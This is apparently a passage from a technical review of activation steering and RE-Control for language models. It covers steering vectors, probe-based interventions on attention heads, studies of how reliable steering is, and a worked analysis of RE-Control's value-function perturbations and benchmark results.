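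During generation, Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the averages were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56. Adding the vector therefore didn't increase sycophancy, although with 50 test questions a change of 0.03 may be noise. Free-form answers didn't always follow the multiple-choice results. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's answers for refusal at about 4.6 out of 10 on average, whether they added the refusal vector, subtracted it or left it out. The corrigibility rating rose from 2.8 to 4.7 when they added the vector and fell to 2.3 when they subtracted it.

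### Probes and attention heads

A second way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the text has some property. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to make models more truthful. The method works on attention heads, the parallel units of each attention block. Each head computes its own queries, keys and values, and the block adds the heads' combined output to the token's activation.

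Li and colleagues took 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false, and recorded every head's output $z$ at the last token. For each head they trained a probe

$$p(\text{true} \mid z) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot z)$$

on four fifths of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3%. The method selects the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and shifts the output of each selected head $h$ at every generated token:

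$$z'_{h,t} = z_{h,t} + \lambda\, \sigma_h v_h.$$

Here $v_h$ is the head's truthful direction and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, so $\lambda$ counts standard deviations.

The probe's weights $\theta$ are an obvious choice for $v_h$, because the predicted probability of truth rises fastest in that direction. Li and colleagues compared them with the difference between the mean outputs for true and false answers, a calculation similar to CAA's. The score below multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The KL column gives the divergence of the next-token probabilities from the unmodified model's. Each direction has its own best strength.

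| Direction of the shift | True × informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference of means worked best, and Li and colleagues used it in their other experiments. Their standard method therefore uses probes to choose the heads but not the direction. A probe's direction may be better for detecting a property than for producing it. If the true and false groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$, where the $\mu$ are the group means. The inverse matrix gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, even if the two groups differ considerably there.

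The intervention raised the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. With the same directions and settings, it also improved LLaMA-7B by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other sets of factual questions. It adds almost no computation, because the shifts from all selected heads in a layer add up to one constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can write this vector into the layer's bias term, and they released a Llama 2 model with the edit built in. Fixed steering at every token is thus equivalent to a very small weight edit that a developer can switch off at any time.

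### Why the middle layers

Adding a fixed vector $\lambda v$ to the last hidden state changes the logit of token $y$ by the same amount, $\lambda\, w_y \cdot v$, at every step. If this raises the logit of "sorry" by 2 at the start of a refusal, it also raises it by 2 in the middle of a recipe. In both places, "sorry" becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to a token whose logit does not change.

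A vector added after layer 13 of a 32-layer model passes through the remaining 19 layers, which combine it with information about the text. The same vector can therefore change the logits differently at different tokens. For example, a refusal vector might raise the logit of "cannot" after "I" but have little effect on the logits for the next word of an address.

The vector also affects later tokens through the cache. The hundredth token of a response can attend to 99 steered tokens, in addition to having the vector added to it directly. Activation addition adds the vector near the start of the prompt, so it can affect the tokens generated afterwards only through the cache. The cache doesn't store edits to the last hidden state, so those edits can't affect later tokens this way.

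### Choosing the layer and the strength

Developers usually choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at each layer in turn and measured the change on held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) runs a similar sweep over every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models.

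Two observations by Panickssery and colleagues suggest why steering works in the middle layers. First, when they plotted the activations in two dimensions, answers that showed a trait began to separate from those that didn't about a third of the way through the model. For refusal, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. There may be no usable direction to find in earlier layers. Second, when they added the layer 13 vector at other layers, it also worked at earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then. The best layer also depends on the target. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked at the first layer of GPT-2-XL and was most effective at layer 6 of 48, perhaps because a topic requires less processing than a disposition such as corrigibility.

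A layer sweep at one fixed multiplier can be misleading, because activations generally get longer in later layers. A vector of length 5 is 25% as long as an activation of length 20, but only 5% as long as one of length 100. Vectors taken from later layers also tend to be longer, which partly offsets this. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the best strength at each layer separately might have favoured different layers.

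Researchers also choose the strength by trial and error. Li and colleagues found that the combined score on TruthfulQA first rose with strength and then fell, as the model answered "I have no comment" more often. They settled on 48 heads and a shift of 15 standard deviations, far outside a head's usual output range, and they advise users to choose a strength based on how much they value caution over helpfulness. Intervening on all heads gave a best score of 35.4%, against 42.3% for selected heads. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers after larger ones lowered the quality of the text, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers.

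### How reliable a fixed vector is

Early evaluations reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on individual prompts. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of strength and called the slope the steerability. The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so with a slope of 2, steering at strength 1 can raise the probability of the answer that shows the trait from 50% to 88%.

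Steerability varied widely within every dataset. On several datasets it was negative for almost half of the prompts, meaning that adding the vector made the desired answer less likely. An average can hide these reversals. If a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 3 on two thirds of prompts and lowers them by 1.5 on the rest, the mean effect is still +1.5.

Some of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that A and B stood for the trait equally often, but the vector for one dataset still worked better when the desired answer was B, and the vector for another when it was A. Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but it cannot ensure that the model responds equally to the vector whether A or B stands for the trait.

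They also extracted vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This correlation was weak but unwelcome, because people mostly want to steer a model where it does not already behave as they wish.

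In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. They computed vectors from activations recorded under seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors from every format shifted the model's behavior in the intended direction on average, and no format was clearly best. On about a third of test prompts, however, the behavior shifted the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors for the same trait worked about equally well even when different formats gave them very different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86).

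The differences within each training set were more informative. Steering worked better when the individual differences $a(x,y^+) - a(x,y^-)$ pointed in similar directions, and when activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along the steering vector. Suppose three of four pairs differ by +1 along some axis and the fourth by −1. The mean is +0.5, which is the wrong direction for prompts like the fourth. More data of the same kind makes the mean more precise but doesn't solve this problem. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different random samples were already nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). Braun (2026) concludes in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a straight line is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. A developer can check for this before deployment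 by measuring how well the training differences agree.

Braun and colleagues' figure of one third includes every prompt where the logit difference fell, however slightly, so many of these prompts may have kept the same answer. They also used the same model and mostly the same kind of questions as Tan and colleagues, so their result is closer to a replication than to independent evidence. Both groups measured the choice of a single answer token, so neither result shows how often a whole response goes wrong when a vector acts on several hundred tokens. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the plus that Ostermann and colleagues give difference-based steering for reliability, since their definition of reliability includes stable behaviour when the input varies.

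Two studies from 2026 examine longer text. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered models wrote training examples for safety detectors. Stronger steering consistently made the examples less varied, and only about 30% of runs produced data that trained a good detector. Successful runs had to balance the target trait against coherence and variety. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including mean-difference and probe directions, on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally increased both the target concept and the side effects. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the target concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance to the instruction suffered more.

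Yang and colleagues also found that interventions trained by optimisation tended to strike a better balance than directions computed directly from activations. They applied all single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way up the smaller model and halfway up the larger one. Some of the simple vectors might have done better if the layer had been chosen separately for each method.

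### One strength for every token

A fixed vector does not adjust to the activation it is added to. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of CAA, because the same multiplier can lead to different behaviour in different contexts, depending on how much of the target behaviour is already present.

Suppose text shows the desired trait when the activation's component along $v$ is about 2, and becomes incoherent above 3. One token starts at 0 and another at 1.8. If $v$ has length 1, a strength of 1 brings the first token only to 1. A strength of 2 brings it to the target but pushes the second to 3.8, so no single strength suits both. Panickssery and colleagues note that steering at every token in their method limits how strong the vector can be before the text deteriorates, and suggest that steering at fewer tokens might allow a better compromise. Heyman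 and Vandeputte report that the measured effect of prompts on activations is large at some tokens and very small at others.

The linear probe gives one way to vary the strength. Li and colleagues note that moving along the probe's weights amounts to one gradient step towards a higher predicted probability of truth. If $p$ is that probability, the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla_z \log p = (1 - p)\,\theta.$$

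The step is $0.05\,\theta$ at a token where the probe gives a probability of 0.95, and $0.90\,\theta$, eighteen times as long, where it gives 0.10. Fixed steering keeps the direction $\theta$ and discards the factor $1 - p$. Restoring that factor would reduce the push where the text already complies, but it would not correct a vector that points the wrong way for a particular prompt, because the gradient of a linear probe always lies along $\theta$. A nonlinear function of the activation is needed for the direction to change from one token to the next, because its gradient can vary in direction.

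## RE-Control: recomputing the perturbation at every token

RE-Control uses a nonlinear function to choose a new perturbation for each token. A small neural network predicts the final reward from the last hidden state, and the method moves that state in the direction that raises the prediction. Kong and colleagues trace this approach to Plug and Play Language Models, an earlier method that changed the cache instead.

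### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to control the topic or sentiment of text from GPT-2 without training the model again. They started from Bayes' rule. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for a text and $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the text has an attribute $a$, such as a positive tone, then

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

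This is the solution of the KL-regularised objective with $\log p(a \mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. The attribute model $p(a \mid x)$ can be tiny. With a language model of 345 million parameters, Dathathri and colleagues used either a list of words related to a topic or a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

At each token, the method adds a change $\Delta H_t$ to the cached keys and values $H_t$. The change starts at zero and grows by gradient steps:

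$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls the normalisation. With $\gamma = 1$, every step has the same length however steep the gradient is. After 3 to 10 steps, the model recomputes the next-token probabilities from the changed cache and samples a token. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model, so generation is slow.

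Dathathri and colleagues changed only the cache because earlier text affects later predictions only through the cache. They describe the effect as a gradual reinterpretation of the past. The words already written stay the same, but the model continues as if they had meant something slightly different.

Without constraints, the updates quickly lead to adversarial examples, text that scores well on the classifier but that nobody would write. To prevent this, Dathathri and colleagues penalized the KL divergence between the modified next-token distribution $\tilde{p}$ and the original $p$ when computing the gradient. They also sampled from a rescaled product, $\tilde{p}^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$, with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95. For example, if the changed cache raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, $g = 0.9$ reduces the 0.4 to about 0.35 before rescaling.

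The attribute model measures how strongly the text so far shows the attribute. That is enough for a topic or tone, which a few words can reveal, but whether a response is harmless may depend on words the model has not yet written. RE-Control therefore uses a value function instead.

### Generation as a controlled system

Control theory deals with systems that change step by step, partly at random and partly in response to an input that a controller chooses. In general form,

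$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, \omega_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the input and $\omega_t$ is the random part. For a robot arm, the state might be the position and speed of each joint, and the input might be the force from each motor.

Kong and colleagues treat a language model as such a system. Its state is the cache together with the last hidden state, $s_t = (h_t, o_t)$. The prompt sets the initial state, and the sampled token supplies the randomness. An ordinary language model has no input for a controller to set, so they add a perturbation to each part of the state:

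$$y_t \sim \text{Softmax}\big(W(o_t + u_t^o)\big), \qquad h_{t+1},\, o_{t+1} = f_{LM}(h_t + u_t^h,\, y_t).$$

In their experiments $u_t^h$ is zero throughout, so $u_t$ below means the perturbation of the last hidden state.

The controller should earn a high reward without moving the model far from its normal states:

$$\max_{u_1, \dots, u_T}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert u_t \rVert^2.$$

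The reward $R$ is assigned only when the response ends. It can come from a reward model or from a simple rule, such as 1 for a summary of fewer than ten words and 0 otherwise.

Like the KL term, the penalty on squared length discourages large departures from the original model, but it measures the size of the perturbation rather than the change in next-token probabilities. For a small perturbation, the KL divergence between the new and old next-token distributions is about half the variance of $w_y \cdot u_t$ across tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. One perturbation may therefore barely change the probabilities while another of the same length makes a rare token the most likely.

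Policy iteration is a standard way to find good inputs. A policy is a rule that assigns an input to every state. Policy iteration estimates the value of each state under the current policy, changes the policy to choose inputs that lead to states of higher value, and repeats both steps until nothing improves. Kong and colleagues run these two steps only once, to avoid moving far from the original model. They start from the policy of never perturbing the activations, so they need only the value function of the unmodified model.

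### Training the value function

The value function of the unmodified model satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s_t) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] & \text{if } y_t \text{ is not the stopping token,} \\ r(x, y) & \text{if it is.} \end{cases}$$

To collect training data, Kong and colleagues let the unmodified model answer each training prompt once, stored the last hidden state at every token, and scored each complete response with a reward model. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per token and up to 128 tokens per response, the stored states for HH-RLHF's 161,000 training examples could occupy about 170 gigabytes. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) lists this storage and the training time among the method's drawbacks, and proposes an alternative that needs no value function.

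The network $V_\phi$ learns by minimising

$$\sum_t \big(V_\phi(o_t) - v_t\big)^2,$$

summed over all responses. The target $v_t$ is the reward at the last token and the network's own prediction $V_\phi(o_{t+1})$ at every other token. Training treats the target as a constant, so each prediction moves towards the one after it and not the other way round.

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 2 and all predictions start at 0. At first, only the third state has a target of 2. Over many passes through the data, the prediction for the third state rises, which raises the target for the second state and then the target for the first.

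If the same state sometimes leads to a reward of 0 and sometimes to a reward of 2, the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average. This is why sampled responses can replace the expectation in the Bellman equation. But with one response per prompt, the data never contain two continuations from the same point in a response, so the network has to learn the averages from similar states in responses to different prompts.

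For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, the network has three layers with a width of 4,096. Kong and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 512. Two layers were enough for Falcon-7B on the same dataset, and for both models they tested on SHP, a collection of Reddit questions with pairs of comments, where users preferred one comment in each pair.

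### The update at each token

During generation, RE-Control repeats four steps for every token:

1. The language model processes the latest token and computes $o_t$.
2. The perturbation starts at $u_t = 0$.
3. The method applies the update $u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha \nabla V_\phi(o_t + u_t)$ a total of $n$ times.
4. The sampler draws $y_t$ from $\text{Softmax}(W(o_t + u_t))$, and the cache stays as it was.

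RE-Control uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and $n = 30$ for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. It computes gradients only through the value network, whereas Plug and Play Language Models needs them through the whole language model. If the third layer outputs the single predicted value, the value network has about 34 million weights. Thirty updates, each with a forward and a backward pass, would then take about 2 billion multiplications, compared with nearly 7 billion for one pass through the language model.

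The penalty weight $\lambda$ does not appear in the update. Kong and colleagues rely on small steps and a limited number of updates to keep the perturbation short. In a simple case, one can work out which penalty this replaces. If the gradient is a constant vector $g$, then $n$ updates give $u = \alpha n g$. The explicit objective $g \cdot u - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$ is highest at $u = g/(2\lambda)$. The two agree when

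$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2\alpha n}.$$

Kong and colleagues' settings correspond to the following penalties:

| Model and dataset | $\alpha$ | $n$ | $\alpha n$ | Matching $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.033 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0.013 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.0 | 30 | 30 | 0.017 |

The gradient of a trained network changes as $u$ moves, so the correspondence is only approximate. An explicit penalty also pulls the state back more strongly the further it has moved. RE-Control's update has no such pull, so the perturbation can keep growing as long as the value network's gradient is nonzero. The number of updates therefore needs a firm limit.

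The right limit depends on the reward model. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make the gradient of the value function ten times as large, so the same $\alpha$ and $n$ would move the state roughly ten times as far. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) reproduced RE-Control with the official code but a different reward model for HH-RLHF, keeping $\alpha = 0.5$ on that dataset and using 100 updates.

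Kong and colleagues chose both settings on 1,000 held-out prompts by maximising the sum of average reward, diversity (how little the text repeats itself) and coherence (how similar it is to the prompt). Diversity and coherence can each be at most 1, but the reward has no fixed scale, so its units affect how much repetition a higher reward can offset.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have a last hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of its output matrix are $w_A = (2, 0)$, $w_B = (1, 1)$ and $w_C = (0, 2)$, and the current state is $o = (1, 0)$. The dot products of the rows with $o$ give logits of 2, 1 and 0.

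Suppose the gradient of the value function here is $(-0.5, 1)$ and stays the same for two updates with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first update gives $u = (-0.25, 0.5)$ and the second gives $u = (-0.5, 1)$. The state is then $o + u = (0.5, 1)$, and the logits are 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Token | Probability before | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
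| C | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

C started as the least likely token and is now the most likely. Suppose the sampler draws C, and the model's next state is $(0, 1)$. Without a perturbation, C would again have a probability of 0.67. The value function may have a different slope here, say $(0.2, -0.1)$, which gives $u = (0.2, -0.1)$ and lowers C's probability to 0.57. Fixed steering would add the earlier vector $(-0.5, 1)$ again and raise it to 0.92, even though the value function now gives a small perturbation in roughly the opposite direction.

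With a linear value function, RE-Control would add the same vector at every token. Kong and colleagues' fixed-steering baseline is almost identical to this linear version. They train a linear layer to predict the reward, then add its weights, multiplied by a constant, to the last hidden state. Unlike the value function in a linear RE-Control, however, this layer learns only from the state at the end of each prompt.

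### Equivalence to a restricted form of guided decoding

A perturbation of the last hidden state adds $w_y \cdot u_t$ to the logit of each token $y$, so

$$\pi(y_t = y) \propto p(y_t = y)\, \exp(w_y \cdot u_t).$$

In the example, the factors are $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ for A, $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ for B and $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ for C. Multiplying the original probabilities by these factors and rescaling gives 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, as before. This rule has the same form as the one for controlled decoding, with $w_y \cdot u_t$ as the token's score. Controlled decoding can give each token any score, while RE-Control's scores all come from the single vector $u_t$.

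The restriction matters in the example because $w_B$ is exactly halfway between $w_A$ and $w_C$. B's logit is therefore the average of the other two under any perturbation and can never exceed both. B's probability is highest, at one third, when all three logits are equal. Guided decoding doesn't have this limit because it can change B's logit alone, and adding 3 to that logit gives B a probability of 0.87.

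Suppose responses continuing with A have an average reward of 1, those with B have 3 and those with C have 2. The original model's expected reward is then 1.58. The perturbation $(-0.5, 1)$ raises this to 2.12, and the best possible perturbation raises it to only about 2.15. Always choosing B would give an expected reward of 3. Controlled decoding with $\lambda = 1$ would choose B two thirds of the time and give 2.42.

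The formula with $\exp(w_y \cdot u_t)$ is exact only if the method adds $u_t$ after the final normalisation. Vicuna-7B, like other Llama models, uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight (*Annotated LLama*). Kong and colleagues don't mention this step, but their equation adds $u_t$ directly before the multiplication by $W$. Kanai and colleagues restate the method as $\text{Softmax}(W(z_t + u_t) + b)$, where $z_t$ is the last hidden state and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the last linear layer. Both equations add the perturbation after the normalisation, so the exponential formula is exact.

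An implementation that added $u$ to the activation $a$ before the normalisation would produce the logits

$$\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(a+u)}\, W o + \frac{1}{\rho(a+u)}\, W(\gamma \odot u),$$

where $\rho$ is the root mean square, $\gamma$ holds the learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term rescales all the original logits by the same factor, like a change of sampling temperature. The second term changes them by the product of $W$ and a vector, as before. In this case, too, the method would change only the next-token probabilities, and B could not become the top token.

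### The claim of greater flexibility

Kong and colleagues say that RE-Control is more flexible than both fixed steering and guided decoding. The comparison with fixed steering is sound, since the direction and length of the perturbation can change at every token. They also suggest that their method gains more from a good prompt than controlled decoding does because perturbing activations is "more flexible than merely changing the final token probability". This cannot be the explanation for the version they tested, which perturbs the last hidden state. That perturbation only changes the final token probabilities, and guided decoding can change them in more ways.

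The restriction is milder in a real model than in the example. A perturbation can make any token the most likely one unless the token's row is a weighted average of other rows, which is probably rare in 4,096 dimensions. A perturbation can give ten chosen tokens any ten logits if their rows are linearly independent, because that only requires solving ten equations with 4,096 unknowns. But it also changes the logits of the other tokens.

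RE-Control also has the advantage that it can select tokens that some practical forms of guided decoding exclude. ARGS considers only the ten tokens that the language model ranks highest, so it cannot select a good token ranked 500th. A perturbation affects the scores of the whole vocabulary and can raise such a token to the top. GenARM also scores the whole vocabulary, but without tying the scores to the rows of $W$.

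RE-Control's main advantage over controlled decoding is that it needs less computation to score tokens. It computes one gradient from the state it already has, and this gradient gives every token a score, whereas controlled decoding has to process each candidate. Kong and colleagues' second version of controlled decoding scores candidates with RE-Control's own value network, so the two methods use the same network in different ways. RE-Control was many times faster in their tests.

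The restriction may sometimes help, because a perturbation that favours one way of apologising also tends to favour others, whereas a decoder that scores candidates separately can make an independent mistake on each one. Kong and colleagues did not test this possible benefit separately from the effect of the value function.

### What perturbing the cache would add

Kong and colleagues leave the cache perturbation $u_t^h$ to future work. They expect that it "should further improve the performance", but they provide no experiment to support this.

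The value network would then need to read the cache, which grows with every token. They propose using a learned vector as a query. Its products with the cached keys would give attention weights, and the network would take the weighted sum of the cached values as input along with $o_t$. The gradient would still not pass through the language model. But in a 32-layer model with keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, the cache holds 262,144 numbers for every token, compared with 4,096 in the last hidden state.

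Perturbing the cache would have a longer-lasting effect. In Kong and colleagues' equation, the perturbation $u_t^h$ doesn't affect the current token $y_t$, but it affects $o_{t+1}$ and every state after it. One change could alter how the model treats the user's request for the rest of the response.

A cache perturbation would not make new next-token distributions possible, because the model would still multiply some last hidden state by $W$. In the three-token example, no change to the cache, a middle layer or the prompt could make B the top token. A cache perturbation also could not produce text that guided decoding is unable to produce in principle. It affects the text only through the token probabilities at each step, and a decoder with unrestricted scores could set those probabilities directly. It would be hard to know which scores to use, however, and a simple change to the cache might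 achieve an effect that would otherwise require thousands of coordinated scores over hundreds of tokens.

Because the effect lasts longer, mistakes also do more harm. Each step would start from the cache perturbed at the previous step, and RE-Control would perturb it again. Belitsky and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation, and Dathathri and colleagues needed their two safeguards to keep the text fluent even with a much smaller model.

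### Two gaps between training and use

Judging from the equations, RE-Control's use of the value function has two weaknesses, though no experiment in the paper isolates either one.

The first is that the network learns from natural states, which the language model computed from actual text, while RE-Control evaluates it at perturbed ones. The state $o_t + u_t$ may not correspond to any text. Since the cache has not changed, a perturbation can alter the future only by changing which token comes next. Its true value is therefore

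$$\sum_y \pi(y_t = y)\, V_y,$$

where $V_y$ is the value after the model has processed token $y$. The Bellman equation would make $V_\phi(o_t + u_t)$ equal to this sum if it held at perturbed states, but training enforces it only at natural ones.

In the example, a constant gradient of $(-0.5, 1)$ implies that the perturbation $(-0.5, 1)$ raises the value by 1.25. With average rewards of 1, 3 and 2 after the three tokens, the actual gain is 0.54. One can also calculate the correct gradient at the starting point:

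$$\sum_y p(y)\,(V_y - \bar{V})\, w_y \approx (-0.42,\, 0.42),$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average of $V_y$ under the original probabilities. Computing this for a real model would mean processing every candidate token, which is the expense that RE-Control avoids.

The error can occur even at the first update, before the state has moved, because a network can predict the value of every natural state correctly and still have the wrong slope. Suppose the second coordinate of every natural state is 0. The functions $V(o) = o_1$ and $V(o) = o_1 + 5 o_2$ then fit the data equally well, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$. Following the first gradient would make A more likely, and following the second would strongly favour C. In a real model, natural states probably vary much less in some of the 4,096 directions than in others, and the data hardly constrain the slope in the directions with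 little variation.

A related problem is that the last hidden state reflects the text so far as well as the next token. If polite openings usually lead to high rewards, the network may learn to recognise signs of politeness in $o_t$. Its gradient would then move the state towards those signs, even if this doesn't make a better next token more likely.

The second weakness comes from using only one round of policy iteration. The network predicts the reward the unmodified model would get from each state, but RE-Control also perturbs every later token. Suppose that responses with opening P get a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while those with opening Q always get 1.5. The averages are 1 and 1.5, so the value function ranks Q higher. But P would be the better choice if later perturbations could reliably lead from it to the reward of 10. The value $V^*$ from the KL-regularised objective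 accounts for possible later guidance. At $\beta = 1$, it is about 7.7 for P and 1.5 for Q.

This weakness is the less serious of the two. If the value function were exact and every perturbation raised the expected value of the next state, the perturbed model would get at least as much reward on average as the original. Stopping after one round would then miss some possible gains but would not lower the average reward. There is no such guarantee when the gradient is wrong, because a perturbation that raises $V_\phi$ may lower the reward.

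A second round of training could reduce both problems. Developers would generate new responses with the perturbation on, score them, and retrain the value function. The new data would include perturbed states, and the new predictions would reflect the rewards for the perturbed model's responses. Kong and colleagues mention further rounds as future work. Each round would require another response to every training prompt, and the updated perturbations could again move the model to states outside the latest data.

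## RE-Control's results against prompting, guided decoding and fine-tuning

Kong and colleagues (2024) tested RE-Control on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all four combinations of model and dataset, RE-Control had a higher win rate than any other single method, and adding a short instruction to the prompt raised its win rate further. However, its lead over the best alternative was often small, and some alternatives ran at settings that probably did not suit them.

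### How the tests worked

Kong and colleagues ran Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on prompts from HH-RLHF, and Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B on 1,000 test prompts from SHP. All three models had already been trained to follow instructions. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, so many stop mid-sentence.

The average reward comes from the same reward model that supplied the training targets for RE-Control's value function. For HH-RLHF this is a 7-billion-parameter model, and for SHP it is the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. The two models score on different scales, so rewards are not comparable across datasets. Kong and colleagues used a different reward model for SHP during peer review, but found it unreliable and replaced it.

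For each of 300 randomly chosen HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 scored the method's response and the dataset's human-preferred response from 1 to 10, with the two presented in random order. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the method's response scored higher. The paper gives no separate number of prompts for SHP, but all the SHP win rates end in .0, .3 or .6, which is consistent with percentages of 300 truncated to one decimal place.

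RE-Control had four competitors:

- **Prompting** added a two-sentence preamble that describes an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers".
- **Fixed steering** added one vector to the last hidden state at every token.
- **ARGS** scored ten candidate tokens at each step with the reward model. It needs the language model and the reward model to share a tokeniser, so it could not run with Falcon-7B or Llama3-8B.
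- **The prefix scorer**, a form of controlled decoding, scored candidates with RE-Control's own value network.

Each cell below gives the win rate in per cent, followed by the average reward in brackets.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.6 (5.894) | 42.3 (3.439) | 40.3 (−5.68) | 56.3 (−4.64) |
| Fixed steering | 64.3 (5.907) | 52.6 (3.449) | 49.3 (−5.65) | 57.0 (−4.49) |
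| Prompting | 66.0 (5.913) | 52.3 (4.010) | 56.6 (−4.83) | 59.6 (−4.45) |
| ARGS | 72.3 (5.458) | – | 55.6 (−5.65) | – |
| Prefix scorer | 74.6 (6.105) | 49.6 (4.397) | 41.0 (−5.62) | 64.0 (−4.41) |
| RE-Control | 75.6 (6.214) | 58.0 (3.512) | 58.0 (−5.38) | 71.0 (−4.39) |
| Prefix scorer + prompting | 74.3 (6.120) | 51.6 (3.619) | 56.3 (−4.88) | 68.0 (−4.25) |
| RE-Control + prompting | 80.3 (6.267) | 62.6 (4.083) | 63.6 (−4.63) | 77.0 (−4.14) |

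The win rates measure how often GPT-4 scored a response above the dataset's reference, which on SHP is a Reddit comment, rather than how often one method beat another. The 80.3% for Vicuna-7B compares with 57.6% for the unmodified model.

RE-Control alone kept diversity and coherence within about 0.01 of the unmodified model's values in all four settings. It raised win rates without making the text repetitive or irrelevant, at least by these two measures.

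### The size of the lead

Kong and colleagues state that RE-Control with prompting outperforms the strongest baseline by 7.6%, 19.0%, 12.4% and 13.2%. These are relative changes, so the 7.6% gain is a rise from 74.6% to 80.3%, or 5.7 percentage points.

| Setting | Strongest competitor | Relative gain | Gain in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Prefix scorer | 7.6% | 5.7 | ±6.7 |
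| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Fixed steering | 19.0% | 10.0 | ±7.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | Prompting | 12.4% | 7.0 | ±7.8 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | Prefix scorer + prompting | 13.2% | 9.0 | ±7.1 |

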